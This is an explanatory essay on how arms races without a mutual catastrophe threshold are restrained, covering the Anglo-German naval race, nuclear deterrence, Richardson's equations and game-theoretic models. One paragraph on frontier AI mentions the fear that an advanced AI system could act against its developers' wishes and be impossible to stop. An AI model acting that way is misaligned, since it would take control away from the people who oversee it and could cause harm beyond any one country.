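# Arms races without a mutual catastrophe threshold and what restrains them

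## What an arms race is, and what the threat of mutual destruction adds

An arms race is a competition in which rivals build up or improve weapons unusually fast, each in response to the other. In one classic example, Britain and Germany competed between 1898 and 1914 in capital ships, the largest warships of the time (battleships and battlecruisers). In the other, the United States and the Soviet Union competed during the Cold War in nuclear warheads and the missiles, submarines and bombers that carry them.

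At the end of their naval race, when war broke out in 1914, Britain had 45 modern capital ships in service or under construction and Germany had 26, according to Bönker (2015), in *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*. In the nuclear arms race, the American stockpile peaked in 1967 at 31,255 warheads, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*. The Soviet Union had fewer than 10,000 at that time and peaked at 40,159 in 1986, according to TIME magazine.

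The more important difference is what a war would have done to the side that was ahead. Sir Edward Grey, the British Foreign Secretary, told King Edward VII that if the German fleet ever became superior, the German army could conquer Britain, while no British victory at sea would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Robert Jervis, 1978) quotes the remark. On Grey's account, a naval war could be won, and Britain had more to lose than Germany. The war of 1914 devastated much of Europe, but neither fleet could have guaranteed beforehand that an enemy who struck first would be devastated.

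By 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union each had enough nuclear weapons to destroy the other. In his speech *Mutual Deterrence* that September, Robert McNamara, the American Secretary of Defense, said that the forces the United States kept on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, and that 400 of them would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. The Soviet Union also had a powerful arsenal, and neither country could disarm the other with a surprise attack, so having more warheads could not protect either of them. They had passed a mutual catastrophe threshold, the point beyond which using a weapon, or recklessly winning the race to get it, would ruin both sides whoever is ahead. Britain and Germany never came near such a threshold, and neither have most rivals in history. Yet some of their races slowed or stopped, and some of their weapons were never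 used, so something other than the fear of mutual destruction must be able to restrain an arms race.

### How scholars measure a race

States buy new weapons all the time, so a definition of an arms race has to distinguish it from ordinary modernisation. In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace proposed a numerical test, which Scharre (2021) describes in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*. Military spending normally grows by 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation. In a race it grows by more than 10 percent, and sometimes by 20 to 25 percent, in two or more countries at once. A budget doubles in about sixteen years at 4.5 percent annual growth, in a little over seven years at 10 percent, and in about three years at 25 percent.

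Wallace added three conditions that budget figures alone cannot establish. The growth must come from the military competition rather than from domestic pressures, the rivals' foreign and defence policies must depend closely on each other, and their strength must be roughly comparable. Other scholars use a different numerical cutoff or none, though most look for a rapid rise above the normal level.

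Part of the disagreement is about what to count. James Lewis, in an essay for CEPA, a Washington policy institute, points out that earlier races were easy to measure because anyone could count battleships, missiles or bombs. A total budget can hide a race in one weapon if a government funds it by cutting spending on its other forces. It also may not reflect a contest over quality or speed. Scharre notes that biologists use the term "arms race" for predators and prey, where each adaptation prompts a counter-adaptation without any spending.

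The other difficulty is motive. Even the Anglo-German case, often treated as the prototype, fits Wallace's conditions awkwardly. Bönker calls the arms-race label misleading. Until well after 1906, British planners worried more about France and Russia than about Germany, and in both Britain and Germany, shipbuilders, navy leagues, newspapers and political parties had their own reasons to push for ships. Many historians of the Royal Navy now play down the race with Germany as an explanation of British policy. But the British building programme that followed the "Navy Scare" of 1909 was plainly a response to Germany, and the label fits the years after 1908. A definition that requires unusual speed and mutual response, but no fixed percentage, can include that period and exclude the earlier one.

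### The security dilemma

Two states can end up in an arms race even if neither wants to attack. The usual explanation is the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make its rival less safe, so the rival responds in kind.

Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open. A fleet that can do that can also raid a foreign coast, stop foreign trade and cut off foreign colonies, whatever its owners intend. Germany had colonies and a large overseas trade, and German leaders understood that Britain could threaten both in any quarrel, so Germany built battleships. Germany already had an army that could carry out an invasion, and British leaders saw the battleships as the part it had lacked. Britain responded by building more of its own. Both countries had then spent more, and Germany's trade was as exposed as before.

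Jervis, however, judged the British complaint half correct, because the German navy was directed against Britain. Bönker writes that Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, the fleet's architect, meant it to pressure Britain into accepting Germany as an equal empire. Reassurance can calm a rival who is merely frightened, but it does little with one who wants to change the existing order, and a government looking at the other side's shipyards often cannot tell which kind it faces.

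Jervis also reprints part of a 1903 British army memorandum in which a participant sets out this reasoning. It considered whether Britain should build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain built the line and Russia did nothing, Britain would gain a defensive advantage. If Russia built alone, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no gain, but that was still better than letting Russia build alone. W. G. Nicholson, who wrote the memorandum, therefore supported the railway. He did not mention a fourth possibility, that neither country would build one.

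In Jervis's account, the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether observers can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Forts protect a country but cannot cross a border, so a neighbour who sees only forts has less to fear. Hitler, however, built forts partly to hold off France while Germany dealt with central Europe. Battleships did not offer this reassurance, because the same ship could guard a convoy or blockade a port.

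### Second-strike forces and mutually assured destruction

Nuclear weapons changed this calculation, but only after the superpowers had learned to protect them. A state has what strategists call a first-strike capability if it can destroy its enemy's means of retaliation and so escape punishment. Bombers parked on open airfields, for example, may all be destroyed in a surprise attack. Second-strike forces are those that could survive such an attack and hit back. By McNamara's account, American second-strike forces in 1967 consisted of 1,000 missile launchers in protected underground sites; 41 submarines carrying 656 more launchers, with the majority hidden at sea at all times; and about 600 long-range bombers, some 40 percent of them on high alert.

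Their purpose was assured destruction, which the *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* defined as the "clear and unmistakable ability" to destroy Soviet or Chinese society even after a surprise attack. Mutually assured destruction exists when both sides have this ability.

Jervis explained how the threat of mutual destruction changes the security dilemma. Neither side can defend itself in the ordinary sense, but attacking makes no sense either, because the attacker would also be destroyed. Both countries can therefore be secure at the same time, as Britain and Germany could not be during their battleship race. A state does not have to match every increase in its rival's forces, since protecting its own second-strike force costs much less than the rival must spend to threaten it. Neither side gains by firing first in a crisis. Deterrence is also relatively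 cheap. Jervis put the cost of deterring a direct attack on the United States at under one percent of national product.

When peace depends on the threat of mutual destruction, defending one's own cities can make war more likely. A shield that works takes away the other side's ability to retaliate, and with it the shielded side's reason not to attack. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) describes how supporters of this kind of stability class missile submarines, which are hard for an enemy to find, as stabilising, and missile defences and large, accurate land-based missiles as destabilising. The same article records the objection that governments cannot sort weapons so neatly, or do not try to. McNamara firmly believed in the distinction. In June 1967 he lectured the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, on the dangers of missile defence over lunch at a summit in New Jersey, and a photograph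 caption from the National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as bemused. In September he described a case of the security dilemma, telling an American audience that if the United States built a heavy defence, the Soviet Union would have a strong motive to add enough offensive missiles to cancel it (press release, University of Toronto copy).

Mutually assured destruction is the nuclear form of a mutual catastrophe threshold, in which the catastrophe comes from the other side's retaliation. In principle, catastrophe could also come from the winning state rushing to acquire something it then could not control, whether or not its rival could retaliate.

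In either form, the threshold can restrain only leaders who believe in it. McNamara insisted that the power to retaliate had to be credible as well as actual. With nuclear weapons, the physical effects were easy to believe in, because Hiroshima and two decades of tests had shown what a warhead does. A danger that nobody has yet seen is harder to believe in. Rivals may disagree about where the threshold lies or whether it exists, and the more optimistic ones will then keep racing.

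### Building, using and cutting corners

"Stopping" an arms race can mean three kinds of restraint. Governments might not build a weapon, they might build it but not use it, or they might build it without cutting corners on safety to get it first. A mutual catastrophe threshold may strongly affect one of these and barely affect the others.

The nuclear race is the clearest instance. Neither superpower ever fired a nuclear weapon at the other, and fear of retaliation is plausibly part of the reason, but both kept building warheads. If 400 warheads were enough to wreck the Soviet Union, deterrence alone does not explain an American stockpile of 31,255. McNamara had given another reason in December 1962, when he advised President Kennedy to take the estimated requirement and "double it and buy it", because he would not risk having too few. Five years later he complained of a "mad momentum" behind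 every new nuclear weapon. Michael Krepon quotes both statements in Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014). The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945-2013* (2013) estimates that the nuclear powers had built some 125,000 warheads since 1945, about 97 percent of them American, Soviet or Russian. Jervis suggests why second-strike forces did not end the buildup. Once security rests on each side's belief that the other would stand firm, governments may read new weapons as a sign of resolve, and may fear looking weak if they leave a rival's increase unanswered.

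World nuclear inventories later fell from about 70,300 warheads in 1986. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) puts them at roughly 12,187 at the start of 2026. The mutual catastrophe threshold existed long before the decline began, so it cannot explain the decline by itself.

The threat of retaliation may even reduce safety. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that about 2,100 American, Russian, British and French warheads are on high alert, ready for use at short notice. This readiness helps a force survive a surprise attack, but it also leaves less time to discover that a warning was false.

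Militaries can face pressure to cut corners even when nuclear weapons are not involved. Scharre calls the danger a "race to the bottom" on safety, and his best example is the V-22 Osprey, which takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. During its development, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition called a vortex ring state. In April 2000 that condition brought down an Osprey and killed 19 American service members. The programme manager blamed a funding deadline, however, and no foreign rival was about to field the same machine. The case shows that schedule pressure can lead a military to skip tests. Scharre infers that a rival would add to the pressure, which is reasonable because armed forces already tolerate many accidental deaths. Accidents accounted for nearly 32 percent of deaths among American service members between 2006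 and 2020.

Restraint can also appear where no threshold exists. In 1922 the Washington Naval Treaty limited battleships and restricted fortified bases in the Pacific, although none of the navies could threaten its rivals with anything like nuclear destruction.

### Why the question now reaches AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies in the United States and China compete to build them, and both governments care who leads. As early as 2015, a group of prominent AI and robotics researchers worried about autonomous weapons wrote in an open letter that the key question was whether to start a global AI arms race or prevent one. Lewis thinks the phrase "arms race" is lazy because AI is a software tool and the contest is largely commercial. Scharre also rejected it in 2021, arguing that military spending on AI was far too small to pass Wallace's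 test, but he warned that governments that believe they are in a race may skip testing even if it isn't an arms race.

Nobody knows whether frontier AI has a mutual catastrophe threshold. Some researchers fear a loss of control, in which an advanced AI system acts against its developers' wishes and cannot be stopped. The damage would not be confined to the country that won the race. If these researchers are right, and rival governments come to believe them, the threshold would first discourage building such systems and cutting corners, whereas the nuclear threshold mainly discouraged use. If they are wrong, or governments do not believe them, the better guides are races without a threshold, where any restraint had to come from cost, agreed limits, the ability to detect cheating, fear of reprisal or export controls. The battleship races before 1914 and between the wars, the bans on using poison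 gas and other weapons, and the current spread of drones each tested some of these restraints, and the nuclear race serves as the comparison.

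## What game theory says can stop an arms race

The oldest mathematical model of an arms race dates from the First World War. Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began writing the causes of war as equations while serving in an ambulance unit, and published a first version in 1919. In his model each country reacts to the other without making choices, so it is not game theory. But in the later games, as in his model, we still have to ask whether each side's response is larger or smaller than the move that prompted it.

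### Richardson's equations

Let x and y stand for the arms of two rival countries and t for time. Richardson supposed that each country's arms change at these rates:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The term ky is the first country's reaction to its rival's arms, and k is large if the country is easily alarmed. The term −ax, usually called fatigue, slows the country's buildup as its own arms grow and its taxpayers object more. The constant g is grievance, the hostility that would remain if the rival had no weapons. A negative g represents goodwill. The letters l, b and h are the corresponding constants for the second country. Richardson (1951), in *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?*, warned that treating nations as this predictable is a caricature, though he thought large groups behave more regularly than individuals.

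The race settles when both rates fall to zero. That happens when x = (ky + g)/a and y = (lx + h)/b, and putting the second expression into the first gives

x = (bg + kh) / (ab − kl)

with a matching expression for y. If both countries have grievances, x is positive only when ab is greater than kl. The same inequality decides whether the race ever approaches that level. Suppose the first country adds one extra unit of arms. Its rival eventually adds l/b units in reply, and the first country then adds k/a units for each of those, or kl/ab in all. If kl/ab is less than one, each round of replies is smaller than the last and the race dies down. If it is greater than one, each round is larger.

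If a = b = 0.3, k = l = 0.2 and g = h = 5, with time in years and arms in any convenient unit, then ab is 0.09, kl is 0.04, and the race settles at 50 units each. Two countries that start with no arms have about 32 units each after ten years and 43 after twenty. If both countries are more easily alarmed, with k = l = 0.4 and everything else unchanged, kl rises to 0.16, which is more than ab, and the race never settles. Each country then has about 86 units after ten years and 319 after twenty.

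Halving the grievance terms to g = h = 2.5 lowers the resting point in the calm case from 50 to 25. In the runaway case it halves the arms at any given date, but the race continues. Goodwill, meaning negative g and h, can stop a runaway race only if it comes early enough. With k = l = 0.4 and g = h = −5, two countries that hold 40 units each will disarm, but if they hold 60 each they will race.

In Richardson's equations, a and b may reflect the cost of weapons, but Smith (2020) points out in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* that they could equally measure how fast a country moves towards a target it has set itself, or the inertia of its bureaucracy. The equations would look identical in each case, which is a reason for caution about concluding that expensive weapons make for short races. Richardson described the equations as "what people would do if they did not stop to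 think", whereas game theory assumes that governments do stop to think.

### One game, played once

Scholars most often model arms races as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced than if both did. These illustrative numbers show what one country gets. Its rival faces the same choices.

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
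|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Build | 5 | 1 |

Game theorists call the 5 the temptation (T), the 3 the reward for mutual restraint (R) and the 1 the punishment for mutual racing (P). A country that builds gets 5 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival builds. Both countries therefore build and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. Nicholson's case for the Seistan railway has the same structure once we add the outcome he left out.

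Suppose instead that building alone had a payoff of only 2, because the lead gave no useful advantage. A country that expected its rival to hold back would then hold back too. In this coordination game, also called a trust dilemma or stag hunt, mutual restraint is stable if each side expects it of the other, but mutual racing is stable too. The two sides therefore need reassurance. In a prisoner's dilemma, reassurance makes things worse, because a country sure that its rival will hold back has the most to gain by building.

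Governments often disagree about which game they are in, and much of the disagreement is about how bad it would be to come second. A country that could survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does. Jervis cites the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb as a case where the two sides differed in how vulnerable they felt. Opponents thought the United States had a wide enough margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters believed that if the Soviet Union got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain".

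### Repeated games and hidden cheating

Rivals usually expect to keep dealing with each other, so each can threaten to resume racing if the other cheats. The threat works only if they care about the future. Let a payoff one round from now be worth δ (delta) times as much as the same payoff today, with δ between 0 and 1. Suppose both countries hold back until one discovers that the other has cheated, after which both race forever.

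Holding back earns R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. Cheating earns T for the n rounds in which it stays hidden and P in every round after that, which is worth [T(1 − δⁿ) + Pδⁿ]/(1 − δ). Restraint holds if the honest total is at least as large as the cheating one, and the comparison simplifies to

δⁿ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 0.5. At δ = 0.9, six rounds of hidden cheating give 0.9⁶ = 0.53 and restraint survives. Seven rounds give 0.48 and it fails. In total payoffs, honesty is worth 30, cheating that stays hidden for six rounds is worth 28.7, and cheating that stays hidden for seven is worth 30.9. Changing one number at a time shows how much each matters:

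| Case | Hidden rounds that restraint can survive |
|---|---|
| δ = 0.9, T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 | 6 |
| More patient governments (δ = 0.95) | 13 |
| Less patient governments (δ = 0.8) | 3 |
| A larger temptation (T = 9) | 2 |
| A more painful race (P = 0, and coming second worse still) | 8 |

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, derived an equivalent condition in a continuous-time model. His time lag covers both detecting cheating and responding to it, so a country is equally exposed whether it takes four years to discover a secret programme or four years to build a response, if the other step is immediate. He also found that lopsided agreements are harder to enforce, because the side with the worse terms has more to gain by breaking them.

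Fearon's less expected result is that the patience that makes a treaty enforceable can also delay it. Two governments have to choose a treaty before they can enforce it, and there are usually several that both would prefer to none. More patient governments can hold out longer for better terms. Suppose that one possible treaty splits the gains 60–40 and another 40–60, and that each country loses a fifth of the total gains every year it goes without a treaty. By his formula, a standoff lasts 1.7 years on average if both discount the future at 10 percent a year, and 8.3 years if they discount it at 2 percent.

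The formula suggests shortening n through inspections, but these can be hard to arrange. In the bargaining model in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019), inspections thorough enough to expose cheating may also expose military secrets.

### When the prize ends the game

Restraint in the repeated game depends on the cheated country being able to race again. If the cheater gains a lead large enough to conquer or disarm its rival, the rival cannot punish it, and the cheater collects 5 in every round, which is worth 50, compared with 30 for honesty. Greater patience makes the problem worse, because a permanent prize is worth more to a country that values the future more.

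Cheating can be worthwhile even when it might not produce a decisive lead. Suppose cheating stays hidden for one round, after which there is some chance that the lead has already proved decisive. At δ = 0.9, cheating is worthwhile if that chance exceeds about 44 percent. Restraint could just survive a six-round delay in detection if no lead could be decisive, but a 6 percent chance of a decisive lead is enough to break it. Slow detection and a decisive weapon are therefore much more dangerous together than separately.

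Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, models an arms race in which weapons accumulate. In each period, two countries decide whether to build one unit of arms, see what the other has done, and then decide whether to attack. An attacker wins if it has at least m times as many arms as the defender. The winner takes over the loser, which then cannot retaliate. If conquest is attractive and arms are not too expensive, both countries build until neither could win by adding one more unit while the other added none. If an attacker needs twice the defender's arms, they stop at two units each, because three against two is not enough. If it needs three times as many, they stop at one. If it needs only 10 percent more, they stop at eleven, and as the required advantage shrinks towards zero, the race becomes permanent.

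In Fearon's model, a race ends without any agreement once a sudden buildup would no longer win a war. A treaty cannot hold the two sides below that point, because a country that agreed to stop earlier would invite attack. Fearon suggests that treaties might help in other ways, such as by helping each side see what the other is building. If a country could build three units unseen instead of one, then by the same arithmetic two countries with m = 2 would each need four units to be safe instead of two.

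In the model, if building up to a safe level of arms is expensive enough, both countries may prefer to fight at the outset rather than pay for the race. High costs can therefore end an arms race by causing a war.

Fearon also considered races between a country that wants territory and one that only wants to be left alone. In his five numerical examples, more than 97 percent of these races ended peacefully at the first step, with the contented country one unit ahead. The contented country arms to deter, and the ambitious country has no reason to pay for an army it cannot use. Observers who assume that the country with the larger arsenal has aggressive aims would often be wrong.

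Second-strike forces matter here because they restore the threat of punishment, even from a country that has lost the race. Models in which reckless racing can ruin the winner as well as the loser need different payoffs, which a later section covers.

### Offence, defence and the price of a reply

Fearon's m is one measure of the balance between attack and defence, which Jervis split into two questions. The first, which matters for arms races, is whether it takes more or less than a dollar of defensive forces to offset a dollar of offensive ones. The second is whether, with the forces that exist today, it is better to strike first or to wait. This matters in crises, when a country that fears attack may be tempted to strike first.

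Whether Richardson's condition holds depends partly on how much it costs to answer a rival's buildup. Suppose one country spends 100 on forces that could attack, and its rival can restore its own safety for 50. If the first country feels threatened by that 50, it needs only 25 to restore its position. If each later reply is also half the size of the one before, the exchange adds about 133 to the first country's budget and 67 to its rival's, and then stops. If each reply instead had to be 20 percent larger than the move before it, the amounts would grow without limit, from 100 to 120, 144, 173 and so on.

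Jervis was not surprised that Richardson's theory fitted the years before 1914. After Bismarck's quick victories, European leaders believed that attack had the advantage, so they reacted sharply to each other's budgets. Trenches and machine guns soon proved them wrong, but the race had followed their belief. Between the wars, Britain and France expected defence to dominate again and could arm more slowly, which suited them until Germany found a way round the stalemate. Because governments can misjudge whether attack or defence has the advantage, a model that uses the true balance may predict the wrong behaviour.

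Whether attackers' weapons can be told apart from defenders' is a separate question from whether attack or defence has the advantage. At the interwar disarmament conferences, most delegations could agree that heavy tanks and heavy mobile guns were especially useful to an attacker, but on little else. Jervis combined the two variables to describe four situations. In the worst, which resembles Europe before 1914, attack has the advantage and nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. In the safest, defence has the advantage and the two kinds of preparation can be told apart. In the most common, defence has the advantage but the same weapons serve both purposes, so rivals can be reasonably secure if neither asks for too much. In the fourth, aggression is easy but visible in advance, so peaceful states have to keep watch.

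A cheaper defence does not always slow the race, however. Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985), in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, considered a defence that makes each enemy weapon 10 percent less effective. The enemy now needs about 10 percent more weapons to do the same damage, which makes damage more expensive. If it responds by settling for much less damage, it builds fewer weapons. If it insists on nearly the old level of damage, it builds more. They concluded that either result is possible without further assumptions, and the answer depends on how badly the enemy wants the objective.

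### Restraint without a treaty

Downs and colleagues compared negotiation with two ways of slowing a race that need no signed agreement. A government can act unilaterally, giving something up and hoping its rival notices. Or it can bargain tacitly, adjusting its own building to its rival's so that the rival learns what it would gain from restraint. They quote the British Foreign Minister Palmerston, who wrote that France should take the loss of the Belgian fortresses facing its border as proof that the other powers meant peace. The fortresses could have been used to launch an attack on France, so giving them up was evidence of peaceful intent that a friendly speech would not have provided.

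The simplest tacit strategy is tit for tat, in which a country starts by holding back and then copies whatever its rival did last. It works without a court or inspectors, but each side has to interpret the other's actions correctly, and Downs and colleagues list four obstacles to this. Rivals misrepresent what they want. Intelligence is incomplete, so cheating stays hidden longer. A government may misinterpret what it sees, and it may not fully control its own armed forces, so cheating can happen without its orders.

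The threat to race forever works badly when one side can mistake the other's restraint for cheating. If each round carries a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, restraint lasts only twenty rounds on average, even if nobody cheats. Tit for tat recovers more easily, but one misreading can set off a string of alternating retaliations. Replying with somewhat less than the suspected offence lets the retaliations die out, for the same reason that Richardson's race settles when kl is less than ab.

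Jervis also suggested breaking one large bargain into many small ones. Two navies that each scrap one ship a year risk little at any step, and each can check the other's last move before making its own. This reduces both the temptation to cheat and the harm from being cheated.

### What the models leave out

Both Richardson's equations and the games treat a country as one actor with one rival, which leaves out domestic groups like the shipyards and navy leagues behind the Anglo-German race. Smith cites Dieter Senghaas, who went further and thought that governments arm mainly for reasons of their own and that the action-reaction pattern is highly dubious. Budget figures can fit either explanation, since exponential growth on both sides may result from mutual reaction, two arms industries lobbying at home, or two countries reacting to a third.

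A third country can also make a stable rivalry unstable. In the calm example above, with fatigue of 0.3 and reaction of 0.2, any two countries settle at 50 units. If three such countries each react to both of the others, the combined reaction is 0.4, which exceeds fatigue, and their arms grow without limit.

Fearon pointed out in 1998 that these games have a further weakness, because their explanations depend mostly on the payoffs the analyst picks. If the analyst treats every race that stopped as a coordination game and every race that continued as a prisoner's dilemma, no outcome can disprove the theory. The only way to avoid this is to infer the payoffs from features known before the outcome, such as how long a ship takes to build.

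Richardson's equations and the prisoner's dilemma are about building weapons, and Fearon's 2011 model adds the decision to use them. None of these models includes the decision to skip safety tests to finish first. One could read "build" in the prisoner's dilemma as "cut corners", but a rival's shortcuts are harder to see than its ships, so they would take a long time to detect.

### Predictions to test

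Four predictions follow for arms races without a mutual catastrophe threshold. They are hard to test separately because the conditions they depend on can occur together, as with battleships, which were expensive, visible and slow to build. The most informative cases are therefore those in which only some of the conditions hold.

1. Races slow when arming is costly, and the side that feels the cost more should ease off first. A race that speeds up as the burden grows would count against this, and so would a war begun to escape the expense.
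2. Races slow when arming is visible. Limits should last longer on weapons that a rival can count from outside than on weapons that a country can make behind closed doors, and they should fail when hidden building becomes easier.
3. Races slow when weapons are slow to pay off, because the rival has time to answer before the lead is worth anything. A weapon that a country can finish and use within the time it takes to detect should produce harder racing, even if it is expensive.
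4. Races slow when winning is not decisive. What counts is the first-mover advantage, meaning how much better off a side is for getting the weapon first than for getting it second. If the leader could permanently remove its rival's ability to respond, agreed limits should fail even between patient governments that watch each other closely.

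## Naval races that ended when one side stopped paying

Battleships were among the most expensive weapons a state could buy before 1914, so the naval races of that period are a good test of whether cost slows an arms race. Cost helped end two of them. Germany fell behind Britain and cut its shipbuilding without any agreement. Argentina and Chile, both short of credit, signed a treaty and sold the warships they had on order.

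### Tirpitz's bet on British money

Germany's first Navy Law, in 1898, paid for eleven battleships over seven years. The second, in 1900, roughly doubled the planned fleet. Tirpitz wanted two German capital ships for every three British ones. According to the memorandum attached to the 1900 law, Germany did not need as many ships as Britain because, even if Britain won a battle against such a fleet, it would lose so many ships that its position in the world would no longer be safe.

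Tirpitz's plan for a fleet of 60 battleships depended on a guess about what Britain could afford. Britain would need at least 90 to be certain of winning, and he thought it could neither pay for that many nor find the crews, as Seligmann (2016) explains in *Was the Anglo-German Naval Race a Mirage*. He expected the race to end when Britain ran out of money.

For several years the figures seemed to favour Germany. In 1904–05 Britain spent £13.0 million on new warships, three times as much as Germany, according to a parliamentary answer recorded in Hansard (1911). By 1908–09 British spending had fallen to £8.5 million and German spending had risen to £7.8 million. Japan had destroyed much of the Russian fleet in 1905, removing one of the threats Britain had been building against, and the Liberal government wanted the money for social reform.

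In February 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, which a leading naval annual considered equal to two or three ordinary battleships. Older ships, including those that made up the British lead, lost much of their value. Tirpitz adopted the new type. The Navy Law of 1906 provided for three large ships a year, and the law of 1908 raised this to four a year for the next four years. The ships also became more expensive. Dreadnought cost £1.85 million, and HMS Queen Elizabeth, planned in 1912, cost £4 million.

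### The scare of 1909

In late 1908 the British Admiralty received reports that Germany had secretly ordered battleships ahead of its published programme. British planners had expected Germany to have 13 modern capital ships by the spring of 1912, against 18 British ones. They now thought 17 likely and 21 possible. Seligmann, in *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*, traced the reports to the British naval attaché in Berlin, a contact at the arms company Vickers, and an Argentine commission that had toured German shipyards while looking for ships to buy.

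The reports were partly right. In March 1909 Tirpitz admitted that he had promised two contracts early, saying he did it to get a better price. But German yards still took 36 to 40 months to build a large ship, and neither of the two ships entered service early. The Admiralty knew how well equipped the yards were but seems not to have known that the firms supplying almost all the navy's armour plate often delivered late.

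Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the navy, was known for cutting defence budgets, but the reports convinced him, and he was ready to resign over the number of new ships. David Lloyd George, the finance minister, dismissed the evidence as "contractors' gossip". He and Winston Churchill, then the trade minister, opposed a large programme because they wanted to protect welfare spending. The prime minister, H. H. Asquith, proposed four ships at once and four more if Britain needed them. Britain laid down all eight, compared with two the year before.

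The British director of naval intelligence had calculated that Germany could start its ships about fourteen months before Britain started their counterparts. Fear of this hidden head start was enough to quadruple a building programme. It would also have made an agreed limit hard to keep. Battleships are difficult to hide, but neither side could see the other's early contracts or stockpiled gun mountings.

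Both governments then had to raise the money. Lloyd George's "People's Budget" of April 1909 proposed higher taxes to pay for warships and social reform. The House of Lords rejected it that November, and the government lost its majority in the election that followed but stayed in office with Irish support. The budget became law in April 1910. In Germany, the federal states kept most direct taxes. The chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, could not get new taxes through the Reichstag, the German parliament, and resigned in July 1909. Germany's national debt had already doubled since 1900, and from 1908–09 to 1911–12 the country borrowed about a quarter of its naval budget each year.

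The table shows capital ships laid down and total naval spending in each financial year. The British spending figures come from the Churchill Archives Centre's *Exercise 4*, and the ship counts leave out three vessels that British colonies and protectorates paid for.

| Year | British ships | German ships | British spending (£m) | German spending (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1907–08 | 3 | 3 | 31.3 | 14.2 |
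| 1908–09 | 2 | 4 | 32.2 | 16.5 |
| 1909–10 | 8 | 4 | 35.7 | 20.1 |
| 1910–11 | 5 | 4 | 40.4 | 20.8 |
| 1911–12 | 5 | 4 | 44.4 | 22.0 |
| 1912–13 | 4 | 2 | 45.1 | 22.6 |
| 1913–14 | 5 | 3 | 52.8 | 22.9 |

The year 1909–10 was the only one of these in which both naval budgets grew by more than 10 percent. After that, British spending kept accelerating while German spending did not. According to Hansard, McKenna told Parliament in March 1911 that spending on new ships had risen since 1904–05 by 166 percent in Germany and 16 percent in Britain. Germany had started from a third of the British level and its growth was nearly over, though the comparison made it look unstoppable.

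### Haldane's mission and Churchill's holiday

In February 1912 the British war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin to look for a settlement. The Germans wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a European war, and the British wanted a substantial cut in German shipbuilding. Neither would accept the other's demand. Britain's naval lead was already secure, and it expected to keep that lead without an agreement, so it had little reason to make concessions. Bönker thinks the talks could not have succeeded, partly because Tirpitz could block any agreement that the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, might have accepted. Germany then passed another Navy Law.

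Churchill took over the navy in October 1911 and no longer argued for economy. In March 1912 he told Parliament that Britain would keep sixteen capital ships for every ten German ones and would build two for each ship Germany added to its programme. In the same speech he offered a "naval holiday" in which Britain would drop five ships if Germany dropped the three it planned for 1913. The plan needed no treaty or inspectors, because each side could watch the other's shipyards and match what it saw. He repeated the offer twice in 1913. He estimated that cancelling four British ships and two German ones would save Britain £12 million and Germany £6 million over three years.

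The arithmetic gave Germany a reason to accept a naval holiday. If Britain had sixteen ships and Germany ten, adding two British ships and one German ship would change the ratio to 18 to 11, slightly worse for Germany. If Britain gave up four ships and Germany two, the ratio would be 12 to 8, which is better for Germany. But Kaiser Wilhelm II replied that a holiday "would only be possible between allies", and Tirpitz rejected it in the Reichstag in February 1914.

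Maurer (2014) gives several reasons why Germany rejected Churchill's proposed naval holiday. Tirpitz feared that a pause would strengthen his opponents in the Reichstag, and the government worried about unemployment in the shipyards. Berlin also wanted a political agreement with Britain before any limit on ships. Many Conservatives and diplomats in London disliked the proposal too. Bönker treats the later holiday offers as propaganda, while Maurer thinks Churchill meant them. Churchill's own words partly support both views. In May 1914 he hoped to visit Germany to discuss the holiday, limits on the size of ships and mutual inspections, but he told colleagues that he did not expect agreement on the holiday. A German refusal would help him defend his budget at home. Grey and Asquith stopped the trip.

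Britain and Germany may have had a partial understanding without a treaty. In March 1913 a member of Parliament said that the German Admiralty had "in so many words" accepted Churchill's view of relative strength (Hansard, 1913). Germany would have given up little by doing so, since it could not afford a better ratio than sixteen to ten.

### Why Germany slowed down

German building fell from four capital ships a year to two in 1912–13 and three in 1913–14. Part of this decline was scheduled, because the 1908 law had set the rate at four for only four years. But Tirpitz had used earlier laws to raise the rate, and the 1912 law did not restore it to four.

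Bönker stresses the role of money. Britain could raise taxes, but Germany struggled to, as critics inside and outside its government pointed out. Adolf Wermuth, Germany's treasury secretary, resigned in 1912 rather than accept more naval spending, and his successor also resisted it. A shortage of money cannot be the whole explanation, because after its 1909 budget crisis Germany borrowed to keep laying down four ships a year until 1912.

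By 1912 the threat to Germany on land had grown. Russia, an ally of France, was expanding its army, and the German government gave its own army priority. The navy had to compete with the army for the same taxes, and in the spring of 1913 Tirpitz complained that the new defence bills' demands on taxpayers were making the Reichstag more receptive to Churchill's proposed naval holiday.

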